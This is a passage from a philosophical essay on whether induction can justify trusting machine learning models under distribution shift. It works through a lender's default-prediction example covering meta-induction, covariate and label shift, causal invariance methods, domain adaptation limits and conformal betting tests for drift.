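New methods keep appearing, and a forecaster who is nearly as good as the best method in last year's pool may be far behind the best in this year's. Sterkenburg (2022) therefore argues in *The Metainductive Justification of Induction* that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool. Schurz has a version of the theorem for growing pools, as long as the number of methods grows less than exponentially. If the number doubled every round, ln m / n would stay at 0.69, and the bound would be about 1.5, which excludes nothing. The limit on growth is a mild restriction for a lender, which might consider a few new models a year. A new model's lack of a track record is a bigger difficulty. The lender can work out what the model would have forecast for past borrowers, but those forecasts are little evidence of its accuracy if its designer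 had already seen how the loans ended.

Bakshi grants that meta-induction is optimal but attacks the empirical premise that induction has the best record. To defend that premise, Schurz must be able to say which methods are inductive. Schurz and Paul Thorn proposed to rely on Norton's material theory, on which local facts license each inference. Bakshi replies that the two theories can conflict. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. On Norton's theory the inference was justified, because a principle about crystals licensed it, but in Bakshi's view her method did not yet have the record of success that meta-induction requires. Sterkenburg answers by identifying induction with whatever scientists do, which is vague but may be enough to compare it with horoscopes. The lender needs a definition less, since its pool consists of particular models.

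Bakshi also objects that any method has rivals that have made the same forecasts up to now and will differ later. In the lender's case, a model that forecasts a steady 80% repayment rate and one that forecasts a drop to 40% in January have equal weights at the end of December, so their average forecast for January is 60%. If the lender had included four models that drop to 40% in January, the average would be 48%.

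Schurz would keep such methods out of the pool because they are more complex. Bakshi answers that preferring simple methods is also an assumption about the world, and so an inductive one. Schurz could let them in and his theorem would still hold, because the weights will move towards whichever model was right once the January outcomes arrive. But the January forecast depends on which models the lender put in the pool. The choice of pool now plays the role that the prior played on the Bayesian view, and Bakshi is right that past records cannot settle that choice.

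### Trust in a tested model

In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky apply Schurz's argument to deployment. They say that when a model does well enough on a test set, a contract comes into effect between people and the model, and people start to rely on the model in new settings. The contract depends on two inductive inferences, one by the model, which generalises from its training cases, and one by people, who infer that the new setting will resemble the test.

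Spelda and Stritecky argue that nobody can show without circularity that the human inference is reliable, even for methods that assume only some relations stay fixed. They conclude that people should trust a model because it belongs to the best approach on record, not because they expect it to keep working. The records would show which combinations of training method, data and model had succeeded in which deployments, and people would weight the candidates accordingly. They suggest that public leaderboards, which rank models by test accuracy, already come close to this, and they want more records to be public.

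A leaderboard is a poor substitute for a record of success in deployment because it ranks models by test scores. Choosing the top model also means copying the best performer so far, a strategy with no general guarantee. Schurz's bound applies to the weighted average of all the candidates' forecasts. It also applies, in expectation, to picking one candidate at random with probabilities given by the weights, if the outcomes do not depend on that choice.

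Their claim that trust can rest only on optimality is too strong unless one accepts that an unfinished chain of reasons justifies nothing. A lender that has checked that the known causes of default still operate has some reason to expect its model to be reliable, as the local view holds.

Spelda and Stritecky are more convincing on cases where outcomes are never observed. Algorithms reconstruct images of distant celestial objects from sparse radio data, and climates of the deep past from ice cores and tree rings. Nobody can check the results directly, so there are few successes or failures to record. People have to rely on simulated or local data and assume that it resembles the real target. When outcomes are merely late, Spelda and Stritecky say, the long-run guarantee still holds but the short-run regret may grow.

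### A frozen model and late defaults

Most lenders do not play a prediction game. Suppose the lender picks one model in January, uses it unchanged until December, and learns up to two years after each loan whether the borrower repaid. It then has no guarantee of doing nearly as well as the other nine models. It could instead use a weighted average of all ten, but the weights could not change during the year, so the whole year would count as one round. If the lender knew every outcome before the next year began, ten years would give a margin of 1.78 × √(ln 10 / 10), or about 0.85.

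Late outcomes alone can remove the guarantee. Suppose the lender updates its weights every month, but outcomes take two years. A simple way to recover a bound is to keep 24 separate averages and use them in turn, so that each can be updated with the outcomes of its last round before it is used again. In ten years, each average has only five rounds, and the 1.78 bound is about 1.2, which excludes nothing. A lender that fixed the ten-year period in advance could use the smaller constant, but the margin would still be 0.48. Lending to more people would not help, because if every applicant counted as a round, the number of applicants still waiting for an outcome would rise in the same proportion.

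The lender also never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* discusses games in which the forecaster learns only how its chosen option did. With ten options and 1,000 rounds, the bound on expected regret for a standard algorithm is about 0.40 per round, compared with 0.034 when the forecaster sees how every option did. (These bounds also take the outcomes as given, so they do not count losses that arise because the forecasts changed how people behaved.)

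Even when all outcomes arrive promptly, the guarantee covers only an average over many rounds, not any particular round. A margin of 0.085 over 1,000 rounds amounts to 85 units of loss, so the bound would allow the averaged forecast to be wrong, and the best method right, 85 times in a row. If a lender freezes its model, all of next year is a single round, so the guarantee does not cover it.

The theory does give the lender useful advice. The lender could run all ten models side by side, record every forecast, and shift the weights as loans close. It could also forecast missed payments in the first six months, since those outcomes arrive sooner. The guarantee would then be much tighter, but it would cover only early missed payments, and the lender would need some other reason to think these still predict default.

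### Forecasting beyond the next round

Sterkenburg also objected that meta-induction supports predictions only for the next round, whereas people want to know whether a pattern will last. The lender has this problem too. Schurz responds by changing what the methods have to predict. A round can require them to predict an event many steps ahead, or a past event whose outcome their designers did not use. Scientists can test forecasts that span very long periods this way, for instance by checking them against past ice ages.

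Schurz then asks when a forecaster may believe that events are exchangeable, and sets three conditions.

- In all the games played, the meta-inductivist's forecasts are approximately exchangeable, so reordering the cases makes almost no difference.
- There have been many games, with different sequences and different distances between the record and the target.
- The pool includes a simple rule that projects observed frequencies and, for each possible outcome, a method that always gives it a high probability.

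He argues that if these conditions hold, the forecaster has no practical way to do as well with non-exchangeable forecasts. Someone who has to act on some set of probabilities should therefore adopt the exchangeable ones as degrees of belief.

Part of the argument is a theorem that, on i.i.d. data, methods with worse forecasts soon lose their weight. In Schurz's example, the true probability is 0.7, and one method forecasts 0.9 in 40% of rounds and follows the frequency rule in the rest. He calculates that, with 100 methods in the pool, the frequency rule has over 11,000 times this method's weight after 1,000 rounds. But the proof contains an algebra slip. A forecast that is off by δ adds δ² to the expected squared loss, because the other terms cancel, but Schurz has δ² + 2δp(1 − p), where p is the true probability. With the correct term, the ratio is about 18 after 1,000 rounds and about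 15,000 after 10,000. The theorem's point stands, but the worse method loses its weight much more slowly than he says.

The pool includes constant methods to reveal change. Schurz imagines that the chance of a tornado in a given season in Western Europe will jump from 0.1 to 0.9 fifty seasons from now. The frequency rule will do well on the next few seasons and badly on those fifty or more ahead, where a method that always forecasts a tornado will do well. In games about the distant future, the constant method will gain weight and the forecasts will stop being exchangeable, but only after somebody has observed seasons after the jump. Games about past events can reveal changes that have already happened, and may show how often such changes occur, but they cannot reveal a jump that comes after the record ends.

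Schurz limits his conclusion to periods over which people can assess forecasts. He thinks biologists who say that all ravens are black mean roughly the next thousand or ten thousand years, and that a claim about all future time would need support from an explanation, such as a law of nature. The lender can assess forecasts only over a short period. By the end of the year in which it uses its frozen model, it will be making loans three years after the latest ones whose outcomes it knew when it chose the model. Ten years of records contain only three separate three-year periods, however many loans it made in each.

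## The invariance view that only some things stay fixed

If a lender's most recent loans with known outcomes are three years old, it can assume that something has changed since it made them. Many machine learning researchers accept that P and Q differ, but assume that one specified part of the distribution stays the same. If they are right about that part, they can correct a model for the change, or build one that the change does not affect.

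### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of applicants changes, but the probability of each outcome given an applicant's features (recorded details such as income and debts) stays the same. Suppose 80% of the lender's past borrowers were employees and 20% were self-employed, and next year's applicants will be half and half. The model is wrong about 5% of employees and 20% of self-employed people. Its expected error will rise from 8% in training (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%) to 12.5% in use (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20%).

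The lender can work this out before any new loan closes, because the application forms reveal the new shares. The general method is reweighting. Each past borrower with features x gets the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), and then

risk under Q = expected value under P of w(x) × loss.

Here each employee counts as 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, of a borrower, and each self-employed person counts as 2.5. The weights can also change which model the lender picks. Suppose a second model errs on 9% of employees and 12% of self-employed people. Its overall error is higher than the first model's under the old shares (9.6% against 8%) but lower under the new ones (10.5% against 12.5%).

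Reweighting makes estimates less precise. With these weights, 10,000 records give roughly the same precision as 6,400 unweighted ones. If only 1% of past borrowers had been self-employed, the 10,000 records would be equivalent to about 400, and if none had been, no weight could make up for the missing records. With many features, hardly any two applicants are alike, and *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that estimating w(x) then becomes a distribution shift problem itself.

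The method also fails if the relationship between features and outcomes changes. If higher interest rates raise the error for self-employed people from 20% to 30%, no weighting of the old records will reveal the increase. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabPFN v2, a pretrained neural network, on nine tabular datasets. Both were more accurate on datasets with covariate shift than on those where the relationship had changed, although the datasets also differed in other ways.

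### Label shift

Label shift is the reverse assumption. The share of people who default changes, but the mix of features among defaulters stays the same, as does the mix among people who repay. This assumption suits cases where the outcome causes the features, as an illness causes symptoms. More people have flu during an epidemic, but their symptoms are the same as those of flu patients at other times.

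Suppose the lender's model flags 60% of borrowers who later default and 10% of those who repay. With a default rate of 5%, it flags 12.5% of all borrowers. If it flags 15% of next year's applicants, then under label shift the new default rate d satisfies 0.6d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.15, so d is 10%. The lender can then correct each forecast by multiplying the odds of default by (0.10/0.05)/(0.90/0.95), or about 2.1, so a forecast of 20% becomes about 35%.

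In the records, 24% of flagged borrowers defaulted, and about 2.3% of the others did. Covariate shift assumes that those two rates still hold, so the same 15% now implies a default rate of only about 5.5%. The application forms are consistent with both answers, so the lender has to choose between them on other grounds. Label shift is hard to believe for loans, because a recession causes defaults among people who would once have repaid, which changes what defaulters look like.

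### Causal mechanisms

Causal invariance is an assumption about how the data arise. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes it as treating a system as a collection of independent mechanisms. As long as the mechanism that produces the outcome stays fixed, the probabilities of the outcome given all its direct causes stay the same, even if the rest of the system changes.

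Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced, uses this idea to look for causes. It needs data from several environments, such as regions or years. For each set of features, it tests whether the outcome has the same probabilities given those features in every environment, and it keeps only the features that belong to every set that passes. For example, debt passes the test on its own if, in both the north and the south, 10% of heavily indebted borrowers and 2% of other borrowers default. Use of a broker fails on its own if borrowers who came through one default 3% of the time in the north and 8% in the south.

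Photographs have no ready-made list of features to test. If the cows in a training set usually stand on grass and the camels on sand, a model may learn to call any animal on grass a cow, an example that Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for such cases in 2019. An IRM model consists of a representation Φ, which turns each input into new features, and a classifier w, which predicts from those features. Training minimises the total risk over the environments e,

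Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), on condition that w is a best possible classifier for Φ in every environment.

If cows stand on grass more often in some environments than in others, the best use of the background differs between them, so the condition favors a Φ that discards it. But if the share of cows on grass is the same in every training environment, the data contain no evidence that the background is unreliable. The exact condition is also hard to enforce, so in practice researchers add a penalty that grows with how steeply the risk in each environment changes as w changes. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) notes that researchers have found failure cases for invariance methods, and that explicitly causal methods generally need stronger assumptions.

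Nastl and Hardt (2024) set out the theory's guarantee in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* If the features include every direct cause of the outcome, and Q differs from P only through changes of any size to the features, then the model that uses the causal relationship has the lowest worst-case risk of any model.

A model with the lowest worst-case error can do badly when the shift is mild. Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome y = ax + s**b**·**r** + noise, where x is a causal feature, **r** contains the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. In the simplest version, there is one feature r, both coefficients are 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses both features then has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², while a model that uses only x has an error of 1 + s². If s stays at 1, the errors are 1 and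 2. If s becomes −1, they are 5 and 2. The causal model has the lower error only when the association with r has lost more than half its strength (s < 1/2).

In this simulation, x and r enter the formula in the same way, so x is causal only because it is labeled that way. The simulation shows that a stable feature outperforms one whose effect reverses, but not whether causes are the stable features in real data.

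### A limit on distance

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) fixes only a maximum distance between P and Q. In the form that Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, the lender picks a distance ρ and chooses the model h that minimises

the largest expected loss of h under any Q within ρ of P,

with the training sample standing in for P.

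The robustness of DRO depends on the choice of distance. With total variation distance and 0-1 loss, every model's worst-case risk is its ordinary risk plus ρ, up to a maximum of 1, as in the earlier bound on risk under Q. Adding the same amount to every model's risk does not change which model is best, so this version of DRO is no more robust than ordinary training. Hanselle and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that the same is true of a whole family of distances for classification.

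Group DRO avoids the collapse by varying only the shares of known groups. If any mix of employees and self-employed people is possible, the worst case is that every applicant belongs to the group with the higher error. The lender would then choose a model with errors of 9% for employees and 12% for self-employed people over one with errors of 5% and 20%. This choice lowers the average error if more than a third of applicants are self-employed. If fewer are, the lender accepts a higher average error for protection it did not need.

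Accuracy can differ widely between groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that XGBoost averaged 78.2% accuracy in transfers between US states, but only 64.3% on the group where it did worst. Group DRO can target such a group only if it appears in the records and somebody has identified it.

The lender also has to get ρ from a source other than the old records, as it did with Δ, the limit on the change in default rates. Any error in ρ becomes an error in the guarantee. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (Sloman, Caprio and Kaski, 2026) proves a bound with separate terms for distribution shift and scarce data.

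### What causal knowledge adds

Causal invariance is the most promising of these assumptions as a reply to Hume because it gives a reason to expect the future to resemble the past. Someone who knows why people default can explain in what respect next year's borrowers will resemble past ones, and why, which they couldn't do from the uniformity principle alone.

The lender can use the same knowledge to decide what to watch for. A new law that suspends payments after a job loss would alter the mechanism that turns job losses into defaults, whereas a change in the number of job losses would not. The lender can also see that the default rate among a broker's clients is fragile because the broker may start advertising to different people. Norton thinks background facts of this kind license inductions.

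However, a fixed mechanism does not guarantee a fixed relationship between the recorded features and the outcome. Machlanski and colleagues stress that such a guarantee requires data on all the causes, which people rarely have. Suppose a lender does not ask about savings, and that among applicants with the same recorded details, 2% of those with savings default and 10% of those without savings do. If half of these applicants have savings, the overall default rate is 6%. If a year of high prices reduces that share to a quarter, the rate rises to 8%, although savings affect default as before.

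Causal relationships can also be local. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may improve teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. They cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that causal regularities often have a narrower scope than people think.

### What application forms cannot settle

The lender has next year's application forms up to two years before it has the outcomes. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved limits on what such data can do. Their learner has old cases with outcomes and new cases without them. They considered three assumptions:

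- The features of the old and new cases have similar distributions.
- Some model in the learner's class has a low error on both.
- Covariate shift holds, so each outcome has the same probability given the features.

Covariate shift is not enough if the features may differ too much, even with a good shared model, or if there may be no good shared model, even with similar features. Both results hold for every learning algorithm that has no outcomes from the new cases.

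The day-by-day contract workers make up a tenth of new applicants and none of the old ones. They might all repay or all default, and covariate shift would hold in either case, because the records contain nobody like them. The lender's class may contain a good model for each case. But the records and application forms would be the same in both, so the lender would pick the same model. If that model predicts default for a fraction q of the group, it is wrong about q of them if they all repay and 1 − q if they all default. One of these fractions is at least half, so in at least one case the model misjudges 5% or more of all applicants. A million more forms would not help, because they don't show who repaid.

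Similar features do not solve the problem, because the theory defines two distributions as similar when no model in the class can separate them. Suppose the models are cut-offs on income, every past borrower earned an odd number of pounds, and every new applicant earns an even number. A cut-off cannot separate the two groups, and the covariate shift assumption holds trivially because no income occurs in both. The outcomes at even incomes could still be the opposite of those at odd ones. Nobody expects this of real borrowers, but the reason for ruling it out comes from outside the forms.

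Ben David and colleagues also proved that reweighting can greatly improve the results on one task and ruin them on another that looks identical to the learner. Something similar can happen to the lender if the covariate shift assumption fails. Reweighting favoured the model with errors of 9% and 12%. Suppose that self-employed people now also repay differently, so that this model errs on 20% of them and the other model on 8%. By reweighting, the lender then chooses a model with an overall error of 14.5% over one with 6.5%.

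There is also a positive result, from Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For classification with two outcomes,

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + d/2 + λ.

Here d measures how much the disagreement between pairs of models in the class changes from the old features to the new ones, and λ is the lowest sum of old and new errors that any single model in the class achieves. The lender can estimate the old error from its records and d from the forms. It cannot estimate λ without new outcomes, so it has to assume λ is small.

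Unlabelled data can still be useful if one makes enough assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings where most of the sample can be new cases without outcomes, which are cheap to collect. But they prove that even under very strong assumptions, the total sample required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

### Environments as cases

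Spelda and Stritecky argue that IRM replaces one induction with another. Ordinary training relies on the prediction that the next environment will match the last. IRM relies on a generalisation from the observed environments to all the others where the same relationship is supposed to hold, and it can fail if a new environment lies outside the range of variation seen so far. They compare this with Reichenbach's straight rule. They add that calling the relationship causal "does nothing at all" to justify the generalisation, because Hume showed that causality cannot justify induction.

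The invariance view does make environments, rather than individual borrowers, the cases from which the lender generalizes. Suppose a relationship has held in all five of the lender's regions. If the lender judges regions exchangeable and starts with Laplace's prior, the probability that it will hold in a sixth is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 0.86, whether each region has a hundred borrowers or a million. Evidence from different regions also may not carry over to next year, because a relationship that is the same everywhere today could change everywhere at once.

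But "nothing at all" is too strong, as is their claim that only optimality can justify trust, and for the same reason. Evidence from outside the five regions, such as research on household budgets in other countries, can also support a causal claim. This evidence is inductive too, but it gives the lender more support than the agreement of five regions alone.

### Tests against ordinary training

If invariance methods work, they should beat ordinary training on data from new environments, but early tests were discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of selecting a model. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best results on all the datasets. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that researchers later saw similar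 patterns on another benchmark, WILDS. It also cites a theoretical result that, under common assumptions, no method can fundamentally improve on ordinary training's worst-case risk.

Nastl and Hardt tested the causal idea more directly. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and trained about 42,000 models for their main results. For each task, they used existing research to pick features that almost certainly influence the outcome. Of the 25 features for diabetes, they picked education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider "arguably causal" set added features such as diet and exercise, which diabetes may also affect. They then compared how models trained on each set of features performed in domains not used in training.

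Models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, both in the original domains and in new ones. In seven tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everybody. Even adding features caused by the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task, improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it. In the eight tasks with enough data to run them, IRM and four related methods did no better than standard models with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found any causes in only one of six tasks.

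Machlanski and colleagues re-examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as place of birth and race as predictors of income, were the ones whose relationship with the outcome changed most between domains. For many non-causal features, that relationship hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some features were mislabelled or some causes were unrecorded, so the theory's assumptions did not hold.

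This is a fair defence of the theory, and Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict it. But the defence is less helpful to a lender, who may not be able to identify the stable features if careful researchers using the published evidence cannot. The lender could check which relationships had been stable in its own records, but it would then be relying on past stability rather than knowledge of causes.

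Another explanation is that the benchmarks are too easy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a test of invariance methods must include a change that makes relying on unstable associations harmful. They prove that, in a suitable test, models that are more accurate on the original data should not reliably be more accurate on the new data. On most leading benchmarks, however, the two accuracies rise together, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Using these benchmarks would be like testing only values of s above one half in the simulation above.

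Even when ordinary training does best on average, it can fail badly for some people. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks and found groups of test cases where the usual pattern reverses, so that higher accuracy on the original data goes with lower accuracy on the new data. Some of these groups contained over half of the standard test set. A search like this is likely to find something by chance, but the groups are large and their members share a recognisable theme, so chance is a poor explanation.

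Papers on newer methods report better results. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method ranks first or second on DomainBed's real image datasets, with no significant gain on the synthetic ones. But it selected among trained models using validation data from the same distribution as the test data. To do this, the lender would need outcomes for next year's applicants, and if it had those, it could train on them.

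The choice of validation data affects robust methods too. Hanselle and colleagues compared several of them, alone and in combination, on image tasks and on models that predict human preferences. Combinations often beat the best single method, but the best choice depended on the task, the measure of success and the validation data.

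## What data can show about whether the future matches the past

The lender cannot get next year's outcomes in advance, but it can collect them as they arrive. It could keep comparing newly closed loans with older ones, and retrain or withdraw its model when they start to differ. If this worked well enough, the lender could measure whether P and Q match instead of having to settle the question by argument beforehand. Some statistical monitoring methods have guarantees that need very few assumptions. The five positions differ on what the results mean, especially when monitoring detects no difference.

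### Betting against exchangeability

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, monitor a model by betting that the data are not exchangeable. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each case in turn. The bets are fair if the data are exchangeable, so a large gain is evidence that they are not.

Betting directly on the next outcome would not test exchangeability. Exchangeable data can have any default rate, and the bet must be fair at every rate. Suppose the bettor will have capital a if the next borrower repays and b if the borrower defaults. If the default rate is d, the bet is fair when (1 − d)a + db equals the present capital. That can hold for every d only if a and b both equal the present capital, so the bettor cannot gain or lose anything. *Betting on Moments* (2026) shows more generally that a fair bettor who sees the full data can never accumulate evidence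 against exchangeability.

Each case therefore gets a score for how strange it is, such as the size of the model's error, and the bettor sees only where the newest score ranks among all the scores so far. The newest case's conformal p-value is roughly the share of scores higher than its own, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the newest case is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the default rate, and the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

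Suppose the lender's bettor bets half its capital at even odds that the next p-value will be below 0.5, which means that the model's error was larger than usual. A correct bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. Starting from 1, the capital reaches 17.1 after seven correct bets in a row and 25.6 after eight.

With exchangeable data, the chance of winning the first eight bets is 1 in 256. The bettor could also build up a large capital later, after some losses. Ville's inequality limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 times the stake to at most 1/20. This is because fair bets keep the expected capital at its starting value of 1, even if the bettor stops on reaching 20. The capital is never negative, so a chance above 1/20 of reaching 20 would push the expected value above 1. Mathematicians call the capital in a fair game a martingale, and a conformal test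 martingale is one that comes from betting on conformal p-values. *WATCH* (2025), a monitoring method for deployed AI, raises an alarm when this capital passes a threshold chosen by the user.

Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, tried a more elaborate betting strategy on 9,298 handwritten digits in their original order. A stake of 1 grew to 4.71 × 10¹⁸, and Vovk judged that a digit classifier would have needed retraining after about 2,400 digits. When he shuffled the same digits, which makes them exchangeable, the stake shrank to 0.0142. All the evidence of change was in the order of the digits, so mixing them and drawing a test set at random would have destroyed it.

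Bayesians can read the capital as a change in odds. Betting half the capital corresponds to the hypothesis that each new error has a 75% chance of being larger than usual, compared with 50% under exchangeability. A correct bet multiplies the capital by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Eight correct bets therefore multiply the odds of this hypothesis against exchangeability by 25.6. A lender that began with odds of 1 to 1,000 would now put them at about 1 to 39, and would still think a change unlikely.

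### How long an alarm takes

Alarms come after the change, because the bettor needs changed cases to build up its capital. Vovk and colleagues measured the delay with wine-quality data. They trained models on 1,000 white wines, ran the bettor on 1,000 more whites, and then switched to reds. The test raised an alarm when the bettor's capital reached 100. Each wine could multiply the capital by at most 1.5, so starting from 1, it would take at least twelve wines to reach 100.

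The median alarm came at the 55th red wine with a neural network, the 70th with a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and the 156th with support vector regression. In a related comparison, the neural network lost the most accuracy on red wines and its bettor's capital grew fastest, so the evidence built up soonest for the model that most needed retraining.

These delays depend heavily on the score. When the score included only the size of each error and not its direction, the median delay for support vector regression rose to 720 wines, and at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm. The quickest alarms, at a median of 29 wines, came from a score that did not use quality and measured how far each wine's features were from those of the nearest training wine.

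The feature-based score appeals to the lender because it needs only application forms. But it can flag a change that doesn't harm the model's predictions, and it will miss a change in repayment rates among applicants with the same details. On the invariance view, the lender can reweight its records if only the features have changed. If the errors still look different after reweighting, the covariate shift assumption has probably failed. Checking this requires loan outcomes, and a lender that makes 500 loans a month will make 12,000 more before the first loans made after the change have run their full two years.

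A bettor also loses capital while nothing changes. In the lender's example, a win and a loss together multiply the capital by 0.75, so after 100 loans without a change it is typically about 0.0000006. The bettor would then need 43 correct bets in a row to reach 20. One remedy is the CUSUM procedure, which compares the present capital with its lowest earlier value, so that old losses no longer matter. CUSUM gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms. With a threshold of 10,000, the first false alarm takes at least 10,000 cases on average, but one may well come eventually.

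Waiting too long can hide a change altogether. Each case is ranked against all the earlier ones, so as changed cases accumulate in the record, a new changed case stops looking strange. In one of the runs on wine, red wines became what Vovk and colleagues call "a new normal", and the capital stopped growing when reds made up a little under half of the record.

Gradual changes are harder to date. Vovk applied another bettor to 740 absences at a Brazilian courier company, recorded between 2007 and 2010. Its capital ended at 100.5, but he found that no version of the test detected anything before about the 650th absence. With two extra attributes and different settings, the final capital was 3,447. Ville's inequality applies only to a strategy chosen in advance, so the larger figure would be misleading if someone had tried many strategies and reported only the one that ended with the most capital.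 Counting the strategies tried makes it possible to limit the risk of false alarms. With three bettors and a threshold of 100, the chance of any false alarm is at most 3%.

### What silence leaves open

Capital of 25.6 is evidence that the closed loans were not exchangeable, but capital of 0.01 is much weaker evidence that they were, because the bettor may have bet on the wrong thing. If the model's errors strictly alternate between larger and smaller than usual, the data are not exchangeable, yet the lender's bettor alternately wins and loses, and goes broke. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) notes that Vovk's method seems particularly good at detecting sudden changes, and develops other methods for data in which each outcome depends on the one before. Vovk does not expect anyone to prove that a betting strategy will detect whatever is wrong, because designing one is too open-ended.

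The lack of an alarm does count as evidence against changes that the bettor would have caught. If red wines had replaced white ones 300 wines ago, the bettor watching the random forest would very probably have raised an alarm by now. Similarly, a lender whose monitor has raised no alarm can conclude that errors did not rise suddenly by a large amount among loans that closed some time ago. Defenders of the local view would add what they know about lending, for instance that missed payments rose within months in past recessions. Given this, the lack of an alarm about missed payments is a reason to think that no recession has begun.

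None of this shows whether the next loan will resemble past ones. The bettor's capital depends only on past cases, so it is the same whether or not the market changes tomorrow. A sceptic can therefore accept every theorem about test martingales and remain a sceptic, since Hume never denied that people can find out whether the past was uniform. Even when the monitor has raised no alarm, the lender still needs the uniformity principle to conclude that the next forecast is safe.

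### The arrival of a crisis

Markets that alternate between calm and crisis make the difficulty easier to calculate. In *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026), π is the share of crisis cases in the training data and p is the probability that a crisis comes next, given that the present is calm. If a model's risk is R₀ in calm periods and R₁ in crises, then

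future risk − training risk = (p − π)(R₁ − R₀).

Suppose the lender's model errs on 5% of borrowers in calm periods and 20% in crises, and a tenth of its training records come from crises. Its training risk is 6.5%. If the probability of a crisis is now 30%, its future risk is 9.5%. The two risks would be equal if the probability of a crisis were 10%, or if the model had the same error rate in both conditions.

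Poudel claims that this mismatch forces anyone who certifies a model to set a higher limit on its future risk. This limit, called a certificate, is calculated from the sample and must hold for every p consistent with a calm present. Let Δ measure how differently pairs of models in the class disagree in calm and in crisis. According to Poudel, any valid certificate must exceed the empirical risk plus the usual sampling margin by at least |p − π|Δ, minus an allowance for error in estimating π.

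That is too strong. The proof in effect treats Δ as the difference between R₁ and R₀, but Δ is at best an upper limit on that difference. If a model errs on 5% of borrowers in both calm and crisis, its future risk is 5% whatever p is, so its certificate needs no penalty, even if Δ is large. Even if the error rates are 5% and 20%, a lender with plenty of records from both conditions can certify a risk of 20% plus a sampling margin, because the future risk is an average of the two rates. If p could be one half and Δ were 0.93, Poudel's formula would require at least 43.7%.

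A weaker conclusion still holds. If the lender cannot rule out a crisis and its model does worse in one, any certificate it honestly issues must allow for the worst p still possible, which in this example is 20%, not 6.5%.

Poudel also gives a sound lower bound for records that contain no crisis. Suppose a crisis has a 10% chance of arriving, and that a fifth of applicants would then be a new kind of borrower. As with the day-by-day contract workers, the records cannot show whether these people will all repay or all default. In the worse of these two cases, any learner has an expected excess risk of at least 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one percentage point, however many borrowers from calm periods the records contain.

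Poudel tested the theory on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. He trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then ran them for two years. Across 84 such windows, the penalty had a correlation of 0.729 with the size of the risk gap when he calculated the penalty from the share of crisis days in the two years after training. When he calculated it from the training data alone, the correlation was 0.084, with a confidence interval that included zero.

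Poudel calculated the "realised" gap by weighting each model's calm and crisis risks by the two crisis shares, so the change in crisis share is a factor in both the penalty and the gap. The high correlation was therefore close to inevitable, and it doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost between training and use. The low correlation came from the training-only version, which used the probability that a calm day is followed by a crisis day, although the models ran for two years. If calm spells last 100 days on average and crises 50, that daily probability is 1%, but a third of all days are crisis days. Poudel's failed forecast therefore doesn't show that better forecasts would fail.

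Eight years of prices contain few crises, so it is still hard to see how anyone could use them to predict when the next one will start. On the local view, the useful part of this work is the identity, because it separates R₁ − R₀ from p, and the two need different evidence. The lender can estimate R₁ − R₀ from loans made before past recessions, and can choose a model for which this difference is small. The lender needs to know something about the economy to estimate p.

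### Retraining on recent cases

People can reasonably believe that borrowers change without running a betting test. Vovk recalls that Leibniz objected, in letters to Jacob Bernoulli, that causes change and so probabilities do too. Many organisations respond to such changes by regularly retraining on their most recent cases, in effect assuming that the world changes slowly.

The best window depends on how slowly. Suppose the lender estimates its default rate from the last w closed loans. The standard error of an average of w independent yes-or-no outcomes is at most 1/(2√w). If the true rate moves steadily by 0.0001 per loan, the average lags behind it by about half the window, or 0.0001w/2. As a rough measure, the total error is

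1/(2√w) + 0.0001w/2.

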